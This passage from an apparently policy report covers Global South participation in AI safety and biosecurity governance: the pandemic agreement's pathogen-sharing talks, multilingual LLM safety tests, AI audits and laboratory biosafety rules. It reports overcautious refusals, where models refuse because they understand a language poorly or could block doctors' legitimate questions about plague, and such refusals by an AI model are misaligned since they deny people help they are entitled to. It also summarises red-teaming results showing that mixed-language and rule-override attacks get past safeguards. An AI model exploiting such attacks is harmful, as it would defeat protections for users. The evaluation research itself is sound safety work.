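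The European Union opposes mandatory contracts of this kind, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes similar resistance among other developed countries, which say they want speed and flexibility. Some of them have proposed letting users obtain pathogens and sequences anonymously.

| Subject | What most developing countries want | What many developed countries want |
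|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Every user registers and signs enforceable standard terms | Quick access, without a contract for every user |
| When to notify | After the country has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |
| Which pathogens | A definite list plus criteria for new ones | A list that stays open to additions |
| When benefits start | In outbreaks and international emergencies as well as pandemics | Mainly in pandemic emergencies |
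| Other benefits | Production licences and payments linked to revenue | Fewer fixed obligations |

The columns simplify both groups' positions. For instance, a few developing countries joined most developed ones in preferring an open list, and governments from both groups suggested starting with a narrow list.

The timing of benefits matters because most outbreaks never become pandemics. A country with an Ebola outbreak might have to share samples with companies abroad, but if the rule covered only pandemics, the country would have no claim to the treatments those companies developed. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries wanted access to the pathogens that cause these smaller emergencies without committing to supply products during them. The developing countries' objection is convincing, since they would have to share samples in every outbreak but would receive products only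 in a pandemic.

Developed countries have the stronger argument for notification within 24 hours when people are already ill. The deadline is short, but a respiratory virus can cross several borders in a week. Their argument is weaker when researchers find a virus in bats in a remote cave, with no sign of human infection. Many countries want to assess the risk before reporting such a find, particularly if the report might lead to travel bans. Setting different deadlines for human cases and animal discoveries could largely address both concerns.

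Contracts can also slow or discourage research. A university scientist who wants to compare sequences would need to register and accept terms written for drug companies, and some might not bother. If too few people study a virus, everyone is less safe. But a standard form signed once a year would take little time, and its terms could exempt non-commercial research from most payments. The delay is therefore a stronger reason to design the contract well than to have no contract.

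Contracts would also bind companies whose governments stay outside the agreement. The United States says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, so the annex would not bind the American government, but an American company that signed a contract with the WHO would still have to honor it. This approach works only if the company cannot get the same sequence elsewhere, for example from a country that posts its data openly.

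### Where the talks stood in November 2026

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the WHO announced that they needed up to a year more (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November after two weeks, again without a final text.

The WHO reported "significant progress" and said delegates had advanced on how to share benefits within a legally binding system and on the role of laboratories, according to the AFP report *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026). This wording suggests some movement towards the developing countries' position, but it is too general to show whether every user would have to sign. The WHO also has good reason to describe the negotiation hopefully, because it is running it.

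Three more rounds of talks are due in January, February and March 2027. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeat their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May, when the WHO will also elect a new director-general. Patnaik, who followed the closed talks from the corridors, reports in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* (2026) that delegates discussed the election alongside the legal text. She expects the Brazilian co-chair to stay after President Lula's election victory, which should give the talks some continuity.

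### Absence, weak bargaining power or a veto

Absences explain little of the outcome in these negotiations. About half the African members missed the BWC's December 2025 meeting, and small states may have interests that their blocs overlook. But Algeria can state Africa's position on pathogens for some 50 governments, and delegations in Geneva already know what the non-aligned group thinks of export controls. Sending more diplomats would help small countries shape their own group's demands, but it would do much less to make Germany or the United States accept them.

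Unequal bargaining power is a better explanation. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the World Health Assembly, where a two-thirds vote can adopt a treaty, so they could in principle adopt strict terms for drug companies over European objections. But the countries where most of those companies have their factories could then refuse to ratify, and the treaty would secure few vaccines for the South. In the BWC, too, governments can keep issuing or refusing export licences regardless of what a southern majority wants.

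Blocking has worked where developing countries held something others needed. In 2007, Indonesia had virus samples that vaccine makers wanted and could not fully replace. The blocs in the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) talks have a similar advantage, since an early sample or sequence from the country where an outbreak begins can save weeks. Their advantage is weaker than Indonesia's was, because a single country that shares a sequence openly can supply it to everyone. Blocking is also risky, since a pandemic that starts before the PABS annex is finished would leave poor countries with no reserved share of vaccines.

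A veto in the BWC is less useful to developing countries because it can block unwanted rules but cannot secure new ones. A southern delegation can refuse its consent to a final report, but that would hold up the cooperation mechanism that developing countries have wanted for decades. Powerful states can block agreement just as easily, as the United States did in 2001 and Russia did over procedure in December 2025.

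The PABS annex could show developing countries' influence more clearly than most negotiations do, because so much depends on whether companies must sign benefit-sharing contracts before they receive a pathogen or its sequence. If they must, developing countries will have extended what Indonesia won for influenza to a much wider range of diseases. If signing is optional, the agreement will recognise these countries' claim but let others decide how much to give, as Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention has done since 1975.

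## Whether safety tests and standards hold outside the countries that wrote them

If the argument from knowledge is right, a safety test or laboratory rule should work less well in places its writers knew little about. Researchers can check this for AI by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and other languages and comparing the answers. The evidence on biology is less direct and comes mainly from expert workshops and from how countries fared during the COVID-19 pandemic.

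### Harmful answers in English and in other languages

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but they do most of that training and testing in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) checks whether the refusals carry over to other languages. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages, and used a second program to label the answers. The experiment used a laptop and about two hours of computing.

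| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 short requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with background text | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In languages other than English, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. Gaikwad calculates that if the true rates were equal, a gap this large between English and the other languages would arise by chance only about once in 800 trials. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the calculation treats the 375 answers as independent although they all came from the same 75 requests. The true English rate could also be as high as 5%, and no Yoruba speaker checked the answers in Yoruba. The experiment is good evidence that this model gives unsafe answers more often outside English, but not of how much more often.

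The gap seems to be much larger when people mix languages, as many do in everyday messages. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) review experiments from their own research group. In one, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% in mixed-language text. The researchers wrote many of these requests to defeat safeguards, so an ordinary user would see far fewer harmful answers, but messages from real users revealed the same weakness. Most models tested on *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes English with Indian languages, scored below 50% at recognising harmful content.

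The choice of model also makes a large difference. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that 18.7% of 60,000 answers from ten models in 12 South Asian languages were unsafe. The rate was 49.5% for the Chinese model Qwen and 20.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while xAI's Grok-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time. A health ministry that can't retrain a model may still be able to choose a safer one, if someone has tested the candidates in its language. Many models in these studies are small or more than a year old, so the percentages may overstate the problem in the strongest current models.

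Developers could do most of the work of fixing safety failures across languages without any new seats in international forums. Banerjee and colleagues report that corrections made in English often fail to carry over to languages with little training data. But in another of their experiments, adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages they tested. This adjustment takes data and effort from the developer, or from a local team if the model is open.

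Gaikwad argues for outside evaluators on the grounds that automated testing searches a fixed list of harms and cannot detect harms missing from it. One precedent is the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people, and they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Researchers had documented the effect in 2005, years before it attracted wide attention, but nobody fixed it. Outsiders who notice a flaw therefore also need someone with the power to require a repair.

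### When a model refuses because it does not understand

A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading if a model gives few useful answers of any kind. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no extra safety training refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major language of West Africa. But an automated judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the model gave helpful answers to only about a quarter of harmless questions. The model's Hausa was too poor for it to be dangerous or useful, so it would probably become less safe as its Hausa improved, unless its developer also taught it to refuse properly.

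*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, describes a similar problem in Yoruba. Most models understood Yoruba poorly, which limited the number of harmful answers. But attempts to get harmful answers from GPT-4o Mini succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on African languages. Its test contains about 1,000 requests in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. Each local scenario comes with two harmless and two harmful requests, so a model cannot score well just by reacting to a sensitive topic. Three native speakers labelled every request.

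Azime and colleagues used these requests to test guardrail models, which screen messages for danger. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Nearly half the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, while random guessing would score about 50%. When chatbots failed to help with harmful requests, it was often only because their answers were inadequate, much as in the Hausa study.

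The team then trained small guardrail models on its own data, and they performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. This is some of the best evidence that local participation can improve safety, but the participants were researchers and paid native speakers, not diplomats. The work also required expensive chips. One weakness is that the American model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and Google's software made the first translations. Native speakers reviewed both, but they may have been less likely to notice hazards missing from Grok's scenarios.

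### What the safety institutes found together

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests. Singapore's institute led the one most informative about languages, which began in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

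On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards against attempts to override the rules were weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. The gaps between languages were much smaller than in the mixed-language experiments and did not simply follow national income.

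Kenya's institute examined two models' answers in Swahili. The models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. Sometimes a model warned that an activity was illegal but still explained part of it. Other answers switched to English or responded to a different question.

The institutes also used another AI model as an automated judge and compared its ratings with those of the human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. On one set of questions in Japanese, the judge accepted about half of the answers that the reviewers had found unacceptable from one model (40 of 81) and nearly two-thirds from the other (19 of 30).

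These figures are only indicative because the institutes ran the tests only once in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. According to Japan's contribution, reviewers could see the automated ratings, which may have made their own ratings agree with them more often. Legal differences also caused problems. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violations in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired.

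The automated judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan belongs to the network and has far more money than Kenya. Japan's membership provided the Japanese speakers who found the errors, but correcting the judge would take better data and more testing.

In July 2025 the institutes began a joint test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that they tested in English and eight other languages. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added regional risks to the test. This supports the argument from knowledge only modestly, because other institutes had set the categories of harm and the scoring methods. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and its membership might have helped the testers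 find and explain the errors in Telugu and Hindi.

### Who can test a model before its release

The agent test also shows how much an institute can contribute without running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of all three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Of the ten institutes, only Kenya's and Canada's had no documented model runs. Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

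Adan and colleagues also studied twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. They rated only two as highly independent. One was a speech-recognition project by Sunbird AI in Uganda. One of its studies used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, which a grant paid for. The other was SAfriSenti, a South African project that used university hardware and some rented computing and had no outside funding. The ratings partly reflect the researchers' definition of independence, which includes control over computing. Still, the two projects show that useful testing can be cheap.

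Money helps less with access to models, because developers choose which outsiders see them before release. None of the five projects that measured models' capabilities reported seeing a model before release or examining the internal workings of a proprietary one, so their results came after companies had already decided to release the models.

The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, under voluntary agreements. China requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. Most other governments have no comparable access. Officials in Nairobi can test a released model in Kiswahili through the same interface as any customer, and can examine it more closely if it is open. They can't check how a proprietary model behaves without its safeguards, or whether the developer fixed a dangerous ability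 it found before release. For these questions they have to trust the company or a foreign institute.

A stronger role in governance would help more with this problem than with most of the language problems, provided it included the right to test models before release. Kenya could attend every meeting of the network and still get access to a new model only when the public does. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" to distinguish it from a shortage of resources. Pre-release access would still be of limited use without staff and secure computers, which Kenya would have to fund or borrow.

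### Why so few people audit systems already in use

In a July 2026 working paper, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments over ten years of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. By the strictest definition, there were perhaps ten to fifteen, although Latin America alone had 234 documented public-sector algorithms. They found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

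Much of their evidence comes from their own organisation, Eticas, including three audits and thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One audit, from 2019 and 2020, examined a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children every month, and local offices used the scores to decide which families to look at first.

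The model's reported accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, which measures how well it ranked children who were later separated from their families above those who were not. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, it identified only 73% of the children who were separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. Many migrant children lacked national identity numbers, which probably made them harder for the model to identify.

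A southern government ran this system, so a larger southern role in international AI forums would not have corrected it. Local caseworkers who knew which families the records missed could have, as could local auditors with permission to publish. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on their advice.

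They argue that the main obstacle is funding, and that trained auditors will appear once someone pays for audits. They say no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent evaluation as a condition of its grants or loans. Their thirteen assessments support part of this argument, because small teams on modest budgets found problems worth fixing in every system.

Some of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's other examples suggest that money is not enough. Amnesty International was denied the access it needed to complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. In Buenos Aires, it took a court case to show that officials had used a facial-recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. The outcomes in these cases depended on legal rights of access and publication. Galdon Clavell and Magaard emphasize funding but also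 call state capacity "the binding constraint". Both claims can be true, since a donor can pay for an audit in a few months but a ministry needs permanent staff to act on the findings.

The study has limits. Eticas carries out audits, so it would benefit if funders required them. The count depends on what its researchers could find, and readers cannot check the unreleased reports. The shortage of audits is so large that missing a few would not change the overall finding, but the study's explanation for the shortage needs evidence from other organisations. The study also supports Orembo's complaint that the safety institutes neglect the risks of deployment.

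### Laboratory rules where a disease is common

Countries with many dangerous infections often have unreliable electricity, little money for laboratories and few trained staff. Dickmann, Sheeley and Lightfoot (2015) argue in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that exporting laboratory buildings and rules to them from countries with few such infections, which often have the most secure laboratories, has often failed because the recipients could not afford to maintain them.

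Rich countries sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, with the strictest precautions at level 4. Dickmann and colleagues propose judging relative risk instead, meaning how dangerous the inside of a laboratory is compared with the community outside. The laboratory's walls, equipment and procedures form a barrier between its pathogens and the community, and this barrier matters more as the relative risk rises.

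In the United States, laboratories that grow Lassa virus, which rats spread in parts of West Africa, work at biosafety level 4, with sealed rooms and often pressurised suits. If the virus escaped in Atlanta, it would introduce a disease that people there almost never catch. A similar escape in southern Nigeria would add less to the existing danger, because people there catch Lassa fever every year. A hospital there may get more protection from a working safety cabinet, trained staff and a chemical that makes blood samples safe to test than from a level 4 laboratory that loses power every week. If the hospital could not test for Lassa until it had a level 4 laboratory, doctors would miss cases, and nurses would treat infectious patients without knowing it.

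The argument for relative risk has limits. A technician who spills a concentrated sample faces the same danger in Nigeria as in Atlanta, and a laboratory that grows the virus holds much more of it than one that tests blood. A thief could also take the material to a place where the disease is rare, so the argument is weaker for biosecurity than for biosafety.

Think Global Health, an online magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that armed forces in Sudan seized the national public health laboratory in Khartoum in 2023. The laboratory held live samples of cholera, polio and measles. Cholera already circulates in Sudan, while polio is rare almost everywhere, so losing the polio samples could have done more harm outside Khartoum than losing the cholera samples. Better rules might have reduced the number of samples in the building, but they could not have prevented the seizure.

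Dickmann and colleagues developed their approach through a meeting of 17 senior experts and a workshop of 23, which included people from low-, middle- and high-income countries. The British government's biosecurity programme paid for the project. The framework was an untested draft, and the article gives no accident rates to show whether laboratories using relative risk are safer. The idea gained support in 2020, when the WHO's laboratory biosafety manual put more weight on local risk assessment and less on a fixed level for each pathogen, although this does not show that the workshops influenced the manual.

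Laboratory workers from poorer countries knew which equipment broke down and why, so they could have helped correct the rules much earlier. Even with suitable rules, a laboratory needs steady funding to keep running.

### The 2019 preparedness ranking and COVID-19

In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which used a single standard to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first, Britain second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th.

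A few months later, COVID-19 spread around the world. More than a million Americans eventually died of it, while New Zealand and Vietnam had very few deaths in the first year. Early comparisons found that countries with high scores tended to report more cases and deaths. This pattern was partly misleading, because rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely.

In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected, after adjusting for age and other differences. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that countries scoring high on a preparedness index did have fewer excess deaths once the researchers accounted for age and under-reporting. But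 the result did not hold with the WHO's or *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths, and some of the team had worked on the index.

On balance, the index measured some useful capacities but was a poor guide to which countries would do well. It recorded whether a country had laboratories and plans more easily than whether its leaders would use them. Experts who had fought Ebola in West Africa might well have given more weight to public trust. But the index's design by northern institutions probably doesn't fully explain its failures, since the most conspicuous was its rating of the United States, a country the designers knew well. Wider participation would probably have improved the list of questions, but only data from a real pandemic could show how much each answer mattered.

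### Fitting AI and biology safeguards to southern health needs

AI is prompting another set of biosecurity rules, which many southern governments have not yet considered. NTI's *Risky Business*, which appears to predate the Paris summit of February 2025, examined 141 countries in the Global South. Only 27% had national AI strategies, and none of those addressed biosecurity. NTI wants these governments to include biosecurity in their AI strategies and to press for regulation in the countries that build the models, without blocking AI's benefits for medicine. Like Adan, it warns that small specialised models can also be dangerous.

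Think Global Health adds that public health bodies have little say over these rules. The WHO gives technical advice, but security agencies and technology regulators make the decisions. The article argues that countries with weak health systems would suffer most from an engineered outbreak, even if it began elsewhere. It also claims that AI can produce pathogen designs faster than trained virologists. That goes well beyond the UN panel's finding, but the argument about weak health systems does not depend on it.

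A safeguard can also do harm by blocking ordinary medicine. A chatbot might refuse all detailed questions about plague because the bacterium could be used as a weapon. This would hardly affect a doctor in London, but a doctor in Madagascar, where plague breaks out most years, might lose help with a patient. Screening of DNA orders could cause a similar problem if a supplier took weeks to verify a university in Kampala but recognised one in Oxford immediately. These harms are plausible, but neither NTI nor Think Global Health measures them. Looser rules carry risks too, because some information that helps a doctor could also help an attacker.

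Doctors and laboratory managers from affected countries could tell developers which diseases they treat and which institutions are genuine. Developers would still have to test whether a safeguard allows legitimate questions and blocks dangerous ones in the languages that local health workers use. The joint test by Vij and colleagues did not cover biology. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites that test when discussing safeguards against biological and other weapons. The citation suggests that companies know about the language problem, but it does not show that they have solved it for biology.

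Health systems need money whether or not the safeguards work. Think Global Health reported that the WHO faced a $2.5 billion shortfall, which had delayed disease surveillance and led to staff cuts. A country without working surveillance could discover an outbreak weeks too late even if it had helped write a good rule for AI models.

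## Proposals for wider participation and their record so far

Governments, UN officials and researchers have proposed many ways to give southern countries a larger part in decisions on AI and biosecurity. Most would supply something these countries lack, such as travel money, trained staff, computing power or their own testing body. Others would create new forums. Organisers usually report how many people came or governments signed, because those numbers are easy to collect. In the table, "changed a decision" means a government or forum probably did something it would not otherwise have done.

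| Proposal | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored travel to BWC meetings | Running since 2011 | Attendance only |
| UN Youth for Biosecurity fellowship | Running | Attendance only |
| Help for states that want to join the BWC | Running | Probably changed decisions in Kiribati and Comoros |
| AI summits in southern countries | Tried in New Delhi | More southern signatures, no clear effect on the text |
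| Global Fund for AI | Proposed | None yet |
| Biological security centres of excellence | Proposed | None yet |
| Five-point African plan for AI safety | Proposed | None yet |
| Southern institutes in joint AI tests | Running | Changed what the tests covered |
| Southeast Asian biosecurity dialogue | Began in 2014 | Attendance only |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed in July 2026 | Membership only |

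### Paying for people to attend

The BWC's members set up a sponsorship programme in 2011. Voluntary contributions from richer members pay for officials and experts from developing countries to travel to Geneva, with priority for countries that rarely attend. The programme addresses a real obstacle, but attendance has stayed at about two-thirds of members since it began. Attendance might have fallen without the programme, because several of the states that joined in those years are small and poor.

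Paying for absent members to attend would be fairly cheap. At an assumed $5,000 per person for a week in Geneva, including the flight, sending one expert from each of the 70 members that missed the December 2025 meeting would have cost $350,000. But that meeting closed on its first day, so the experts would have had almost nothing to influence. Travel money is more useful for the working group, where delegates draft texts, and when a country can send the same person each time.

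The UN's Youth for Biosecurity fellowship is for people earlier in their careers. UNODA lists 21 fellows for 2026, from 18 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They include a doctor from Zambia, a co-founder of Ecuador's first biosecurity organisation, and an Indian researcher who studies DNA order screening. Only a few seem able to affect an official position soon. Fatima AlHamadi works for Qatar's national committee on prohibited weapons, Garba Ide Moumouni for Niger's biosafety unit, and Winnie Agwang for Uganda's national health laboratory. Okechukwu Obasi of Nigeria works on disarmament at the African Union Commission, so what he learns could reach many delegations. Most of the others are researchers or students, and any effect they have on negotiations may take years.

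Training can also help talented people to leave, as the careers of many southern members of the UN's scientific panel on AI suggest. There is little sign of this yet among the fellows, as only one, Jezabel Gigena of Argentina, lists a current place at a northern institution, Ulster University in the United Kingdom. But many people emigrate later in their careers, so the organisers would have to follow the fellows for five or ten years. They would also need a comparison group, since someone who wins a fellowship and later joins a delegation might have done so anyway. They could create this group by drawing lots among equally good applicants.

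The best evidence that outside help can change a country's decision comes from Kiribati and Comoros, which both joined the BWC in 2025 after UN officials organised workshops and visits for them. They might have joined eventually without this help, but neither had done so in more than four decades of independence. However, each country was deciding only on its own membership, and joining did not change what the treaty requires of others.

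Travel grants do not help people who cannot get visas. In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre recommended holding the third and later sessions of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global South. It also asked the organisers of future international events to set aside money and technical help for developing countries. It cited the New Delhi summit as a successful trial.

That summit supports the argument about attendance, since 25 southern countries signed a summit declaration there for the first time. It is much weaker evidence that the location gave them influence, because the text had already moved away from safety at the Paris summit. Moving the Dialogue would also make attendance more expensive for some of the countries it is meant to help. Most of the smallest states keep diplomats in New York, and many would have to pay for travel to a session in Nairobi or Jakarta.

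### Money, computers and training

In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to finance digital skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. The idea came from the UN AI Advisory Body. In a 2025 report on voluntary financing, which the South Centre quotes, Guterres described the aim as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country.

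The $3 billion fund would pay for little data centre capacity per country. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, it would give each about $22 million. The South Centre's brief cites industry estimates of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt for the cheaper data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, so each share would build about four megawatts, not including the cost of electricity. Construction in Africa can cost 10 to 20% more than the global average, and tropical heat raises maintenance costs because parts need more frequent servicing.

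For safety work, a few shared centres for testing models would probably be a better use of the money. Governments would still have to agree on where to put the centres and who could use them first, and voluntary funding gives donors influence over these decisions. A donor worried about biological weapons might also require recipients to add biosecurity to their AI strategies, which might be sensible but would reflect the donor's priorities and not necessarily the recipient's.

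Cassidy Nelson proposes that BWC members count cloud computing and credits for secure access to AI models as assistance under Article X. Her proposal appears in *Panelists' Recommendations*, a set of suggestions to BWC members published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She thinks using existing computers this way would spread the benefits of modern biology without the risks of shipping hardware or publishing the weights of sensitive models.

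Remote access is safer mainly because the supplier can withdraw it from someone who misuses it, but the supplier could also withdraw it for political reasons. A laboratory in Havana that relied on an American cloud service might suddenly lose its computing power, while a machine it owned would keep working. Cloud credits would also do little for the many members that have asked for stronger laboratories and health services.

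Geoffrey Otim, another of the panellists, proposes common rules for AI tools that help design biological molecules. Developers would use similar safety filters, set access levels according to risk, and accept audits. Otim also wants the rules to guarantee southern scientists access to the safeguarded tools, which responds to the worry that "safety" will become an excuse to refuse them technology. Agreement would be hard to reach, since BWC members have yet to settle even the cooperation and science mechanisms. A voluntary code therefore seems more likely than a binding one.

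Staff also need to know how to use what they receive. Julius Cesar Trajano, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, recommends Biological Security Centres of Excellence that would train people through regional hubs. The courses would cover "cyberbiosecurity", the protection of genetic data and computer-controlled laboratories from hackers. They would be split into separate modules, so technicians could take one without leaving work for months.

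The European Union has supported similar centres for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks since 2010, so a new network would have to offer something they do not. The courses may also not address a laboratory's most urgent need. Hackers are a serious threat to an automated laboratory with a large genetic database, but a laboratory without reliable electricity may need a generator first. Local managers should therefore help choose the courses.

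Southern laboratories could also train one another. A manager in Kampala who has kept a safety cabinet working through power cuts probably has better advice for a colleague in Malawi than a specialist from Atlanta does. Some academic links of this kind already exist. Lamarana Jallow, one of the UN's fellows, lectures at the University of The Gambia while studying for a doctorate at the University of Ghana. Mentoring within a region eases the problems of donor control and emigration, though someone still has to pay for the mentor's time. It would reduce accidents and improve diagnoses, but would do little to change what international forums decide.

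### Safety institutes of their own

Segun and colleagues want African countries to build their own capacity for AI safety. Their plan has five parts:

- policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to harm from AI;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI, from school lessons to free online courses;
- an early-warning system, with test sets for at least 25 African languages;
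- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks specific to the continent and represent African priorities abroad. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. This would be difficult because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

The plan has little existing work to build on. Of the 41 African countries in the index that Segun and colleagues use, only Kenya had evidence of government policy, government action and work by outside groups on AI safety. The index used data from November 2021 to November 2023, so it doesn't cover later efforts such as South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework.

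The early-warning system, the most ambitious part of the plan, would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation spreading through social media, messaging services and radio, in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo. It could catch incitement to violence that a platform's own moderators miss. Segun and colleagues report that Meta's moderation failed to flag some hate speech in Ethiopia during the war in Tigray.

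The same system would let whoever ran it monitor political speech. Segun and colleagues themselves describe how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts, and how activists feared that Ugandan police would misuse facial recognition. Their plan puts human rights first, but that principle would offer little protection if an interior ministry controlled the software. A university or an independent election commission would be a safer operator, provided a court could review its work.

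A separate forum would also duplicate some of the African Union's work. The Union's AI strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and the Union has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security. The forum would probably bring together many of the same people. Segun and colleagues also look to companies and non-profits for funding, but an institute that takes money from AI companies may find it harder to publish bad results about their products.

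Segun and colleagues write that experts living abroad and groups outside government do much of the existing work on AI safety. A continental institute with well-paid jobs in Nairobi or Accra might bring some of those experts home, but it might also hire the few specialists who now work for national regulators. Temporary postings from those regulators would reduce the damage, because staff would return with new skills.

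Kenya's experience suggests that a country can contribute before it has a full institute. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it in the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 Segun and colleagues still found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa. But the tasks Kenya wrote for the joint test of AI agents changed what the network tested, which is evidence that Kenya had influence, although other members controlled the methods.

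Singapore had more control because its institute led the joint test of languages, but it is so rich that its success is weak evidence of what Malawi or Laos could do. India's government announced a safety institute in January 2025, whose work would be spread among universities and other partners. India was still not in the network when the test of AI agents began that July. An institute outside the network can advise its own government, but it has no say over the methods that members develop together.

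### Regional meetings

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, began an informal biosecurity dialogue with Southeast Asian specialists in 2014. Because the participants do not negotiate for their governments, they can discuss a laboratory accident or a weak law without committing anyone to a response. The lack of commitments also makes any effect hard to trace, since a health minister who tightens a law after a meeting may have planned the change already. As the organiser, the American centre also has some control over the agenda and the guest list, even if the participants value the discussions.

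Trajano proposes a larger role for ASEAN, which tries to narrow the gaps in development between its members. It could work with UN agencies to offer technical help, bring governments and companies together, and support safeguards against the misuse of AI in biological research. Its members would have more control over this work than over a foreign-run dialogue. But ASEAN works by consensus and has so far preferred voluntary guidance on AI, so it would be more likely to produce advice than rules.

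Regional groups are probably most useful when their members agree on a text before a larger negotiation. African states have done this in the talks on sharing pathogens. A regional meeting that ends without a common proposal may still train people and build trust, but it doesn't give small delegations a text to use in negotiations in Geneva.

### Asking more of existing bodies and companies

The South Centre's policy brief attributes part of the problem to the number of forums, which have overlapping agendas and sometimes contradict each other. A ministry with three specialists cannot follow them all. The brief recommends closer links between the AI summits and the UN's work, so that governments do not start again at each meeting. This would require little money, but every host would have to accept some limits on its own agenda.

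Danish wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to study what keeps developing countries out of these forums and to call for resources to help them. Studying the barriers fits the panel's task of summarising evidence, but calling for resources is harder to reconcile with its mandate, which requires "non-prescriptive" reports. Danish also proposes indicators for tracking how access to AI and its benefits change over time. Similar indicators for participation could record whether a sponsored country made a proposal and whether the final text included it.

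Some proposals concern companies. At the New Delhi summit, AI developers voluntarily committed to strengthening tests of their models across languages and cultures. They are supposed to report their progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, so a summit meant to represent the South relies on a reporting system that began in the G7, a group of rich countries. If developers keep the commitment, it could help a Hausa speaker more than sending another diplomat to a summit would. But developers would be reporting on themselves, and they could choose the languages in which their models do well.

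### China's new AI organisation

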